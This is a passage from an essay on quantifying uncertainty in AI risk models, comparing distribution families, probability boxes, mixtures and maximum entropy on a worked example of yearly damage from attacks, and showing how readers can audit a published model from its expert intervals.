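The modeller can then say which decisions depend on the family. Suppose a defence would prevent all the damage, and the buyer cares only about expected cost. At $300 million a year, the defence is worth buying under all three fits, even though their means differ by a factor of more than six, so the decision doesn't depend on the family. At $2 billion a year it does, because the defence is worth buying under the normals and the log-logistics but not under the lognormals. The case for buying under the log-logistics almost disappears once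 success rates are limited to 100%.

The same table should include a run with correlated inputs. If the logarithms of the number of attacks and the loss per success have a correlation of 0.5, the lognormal mean rises from $1.0 billion to $2.7 billion, and the chance of exceeding $100 billion rises to 1 in 280. This correlation raises the mean about as much as switching every input to a log-logistic does, and it raises the chance of exceeding $100 billion by more than the switch does.

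### Probability boxes

Refitting tests only the families the modeller thinks of. Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) point out that the usual approach forces the expert's beliefs into one convenient family and ignores the many other distributions that match the same statements. A probability box, or p-box, keeps all of them between two cumulative curves, one above and one below every distribution that fits what the expert said.

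For the loss, the p-box bounds the cumulative probability between 0 and 5% below $1 million, between 5% and 95% from $1 million to $100 million, and at least 95% above that. Troffaes and Destercke (2011) note in *Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* that p-boxes arise naturally when experts give only a few quantiles. If the expert adds a median, the upper and lower bounds meet at that point.

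Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, describes how to put p-boxes through a model:

1. Cut each input's probability scale into slices, and find the range of values that each slice could hold.
2. Combine the slices of all the inputs, and find the model's lowest and highest output for every combination.
3. Give each combination a probability, then add these up to get lower and upper curves for the output.

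Each input in the attack example has a 5% chance of falling between zero and the lower end of its interval, a 90% chance of falling inside the interval and a 5% chance of falling above it. This makes 27 combinations for the three inputs. In the most likely one, which has a probability of 0.9³, or 72.9%, all three inputs fall inside their intervals. The output then ranges from 10 × 1% × $1 million, or $100,000, to 1,000 × 50% × $100 million, or $50 billion. These are also the limits on the median, because more than half the probability could sit at either end of that range.

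| What the experts have stated | Median damage | Mean damage | Chance above $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three intervals | $100,000 to $50 billion | at least $12 million | 0 to 9.75% |
| Also medians of 100 attacks, 7% and $10 million | $1 million to $1 billion | at least $60 million | 0 to 9.75% |
| Also 99th percentiles of 4,000 attacks and $400 million | $1 million to $1 billion | at least $100 million | 0 to 3.9% |

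The mean has no upper limit in any row. Adding medians as constraints shrinks the range for the median damage from a factor of 500,000 to a factor of 1,000, but doesn't narrow the range for the chance of the extreme outcome. Adding the 99th percentiles cuts the highest possible chance of that outcome by more than half. A p-box can therefore show which extra question would help most, even when its bounds are too wide to serve as an estimate.

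The table assumes that the inputs are independent. In Iskandar's method, dependence changes only the probabilities of the combinations, not the ranges of the slices. If nobody knows how the inputs are related, a computer searches through every set of probabilities that preserves each input's slices. For the three intervals, this raises the highest possible chance of exceeding $100 billion only from 9.75% to 10%, because the bound under independence was already loose. Dependence can matter much more in other models. In Iskandar's illustrative decision model, analyses that ignored or simplified it produced narrower ranges of plausible outcomes.

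### Are the bounds too wide to use?

The p-box can't settle whether to buy the defence costing $300 million a year. The mean damage could be $12 million or unlimited, so buying and not buying are both defensible. Capping attacks at 10,000 a year and losses at $10 billion each doesn't settle it either, because the mean could still be as high as $414 billion.

Ferson and colleagues answer that the width of the bounds doesn't matter if they are the tightest the evidence allows, and that we must accept broad uncertainty if an honest assessment requires it. This is a good reply to someone who wants narrower bounds without more evidence, but a weaker one when the expert has further beliefs that nobody asked about, such as that a loss is more likely to be $10 million than $99 million.

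Greenland (2004), in *Bounding Analysis as an Inadequately Specified Methodology*, criticised the inputs to a study that bounded the share of lung cancer deaths due to poorly understood causes. The study used 70% as the lower bound for the share due to smoking. Greenland asked why the bound was 70% and not 67% or 75%, and suspected a preference for round numbers. The calculation used the remaining 30%, so raising the bound to 75% would have cut that remainder by a sixth. He concluded that defining bounds properly takes so much work that analysts may as well do a full probabilistic analysis, which is more informative.

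All six numbers in the attack example are round too. A p-box protects against choosing the wrong distribution shape, but it treats the stated percentiles as exact. If the experts' intervals are too narrow, the true distribution can lie outside the p-box.

Some statisticians object to interval methods altogether. O'Hagan and Oakley (2004) argue that probability is the only logical way to represent uncertainty. On this view, imprecise answers come from measuring beliefs badly, and the remedy is better elicitation. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014), in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, disagree because the decision-maker is usually not the person who supplied the probabilities. A politician may reasonably want to know which results follow from the evidence and which from an analyst's assumptions. But Flage and colleagues concede that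 risk analysts have not broadly accepted interval methods, and that experts may find it no easier to agree on two bounds than on one probability.

Sahlin, Troffaes and Edsman (2021), in *Robust Decision Analysis under Severe Uncertainty and Ambiguous Tradeoffs*, applied bounds to the management of an invasive species, covering both the probability distributions and the value placed on each outcome. For AI risk models, I think a p-box works best as a check alongside an ordinary estimate. It shows that the experts' intervals alone allow a chance of up to 9.75%, compared with 0.08% under the lognormal model, but it can't establish whether $1 billion is the right expected damage.

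### Mixtures over families

A mixture gives each family a weight and draws from each in proportion to its weight. If the normal, lognormal and log-logistic versions of the attack model each get a third of the runs, the mean is $3.4 billion and the chance of exceeding $100 billion is about 1 in 1,050.

The modeller has to decide whether to draw the family once per run or separately for each input. Separate draws lower the mean to $2.8 billion. A single draw makes more sense if the modeller is unsure whether these experts think in dollars or in multiples, since the answer probably applies to all their intervals.

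Ferson and colleagues object that a mixture averages incompatible theories and can understate the risk in the tail. Here, the mixture gives half the chance of extreme damage that the log-logistic gives. They prefer an envelope, which bounds the results of all the candidate models. For the chance of extreme damage, it would run from 4 in a million to 1 in 500.

Their objection is strongest when the output describes how often something happens. If the log-logistic is right, extreme damage occurs at the log-logistic's rate, and no long-run record would match the mixture. But for a single decision about expected damage, someone who assigns each family a one-third probability should use the mixture's mean. The main difficulty is justifying the weights. With equal weights, the normal fits contribute more than 60% of the mixture's mean, although they are the least plausible of the three because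 they allow negative damage. A modeller who uses a mixture should therefore also publish the separate results, so that readers can apply their own weights.

### Maximum entropy

The maximum entropy rule picks the density f that matches the stated facts and has the largest value of −∫ f(x) ln f(x) dx, a measure of how spread out the density is. If the facts are two percentiles and two limits, the chosen density is flat between each neighbouring pair of these four values. Cooke's Classical Model uses the same density when its background is flat.

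The rule seems to add nothing to what the expert said, but the result depends heavily on the limits. For the loss, with a minimum of zero:

| Upper limit on the loss | Mean loss | Chance of a loss above $1 billion | Mean yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $53 million | 0 | $2.0 billion |
| $1 billion | $73 million | 0 | $2.8 billion |
| $10 billion | $298 million | 4.5% | $11.4 billion |

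The last column keeps lognormals for the other two inputs. With no upper limit, the method gives no answer, because spreading the top 5% over a wider range always increases the entropy. Fixing the mean as well would solve this and give the top 5% an exponential tail, but the mean is usually what the modeller wants to find out.

The result also depends on the scale, as it does for the uniform distribution. Greenland objects to the uniform, calling it an extreme choice that is almost never plausible in his field, epidemiology, given the background evidence. Ferson and colleagues start from the same constraints as maximum entropy but keep every distribution that satisfies them. This avoids an arbitrary choice but gives the very wide bounds described above.

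### Auditing a published model from its intervals

A reader who has only the intervals and the headline result can partly check that result with a calculator. If the model multiplies its inputs, the reader can start by multiplying the upper ends of the intervals, which gives $50 billion in the attack example. A larger result requires at least one input above its expert's interval. With three independent 90% intervals, the chance of a result above $50 billion is therefore at most 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Any estimate of the chance of damage above $100 billion depends on tails that the experts did not supply.

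The next check compares the headline estimate with two simple products. Multiplying the midpoints gives $6.5 billion, and multiplying the geometric means gives $71 million. If the published mean is close to $6.5 billion, the modeller probably used normal or uniform distributions, which both give that mean. If it is close to $1.0 billion, the modeller probably used lognormals. A published "expected damage" of $71 million would suggest that someone reported a median as a mean, or multiplied central guesses without running a simulation.

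If the report gives both a mean and a median, their ratio is a further test. For a lognormal output, σ is √(2 ln(mean/median)). A ratio of 14.4 gives 2.31, which matches the σ calculated from the three intervals. A much smaller ratio suggests bounded distributions or an undisclosed cut-off, and a much larger one suggests heavier tails or correlated inputs.

The widths also show which input deserves the most attention. Squaring each ln(U/L) and dividing by the sum of the squares gives each input's share of the variance on the log scale: 37% for the number of attacks, 27% for the success rate and 37% for the loss. A modeller who defends the success rate at length but says little about how they fitted the losses has probably concentrated on the wrong input.

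For 80% intervals, each σ is ln(U/L)/2.563. If the model adds its inputs, the reader can add the means but not the medians. Models with feedback, such as forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development, are too complicated for this arithmetic. For those, the reader needs the code and can rerun it, refitting one interval at a time.
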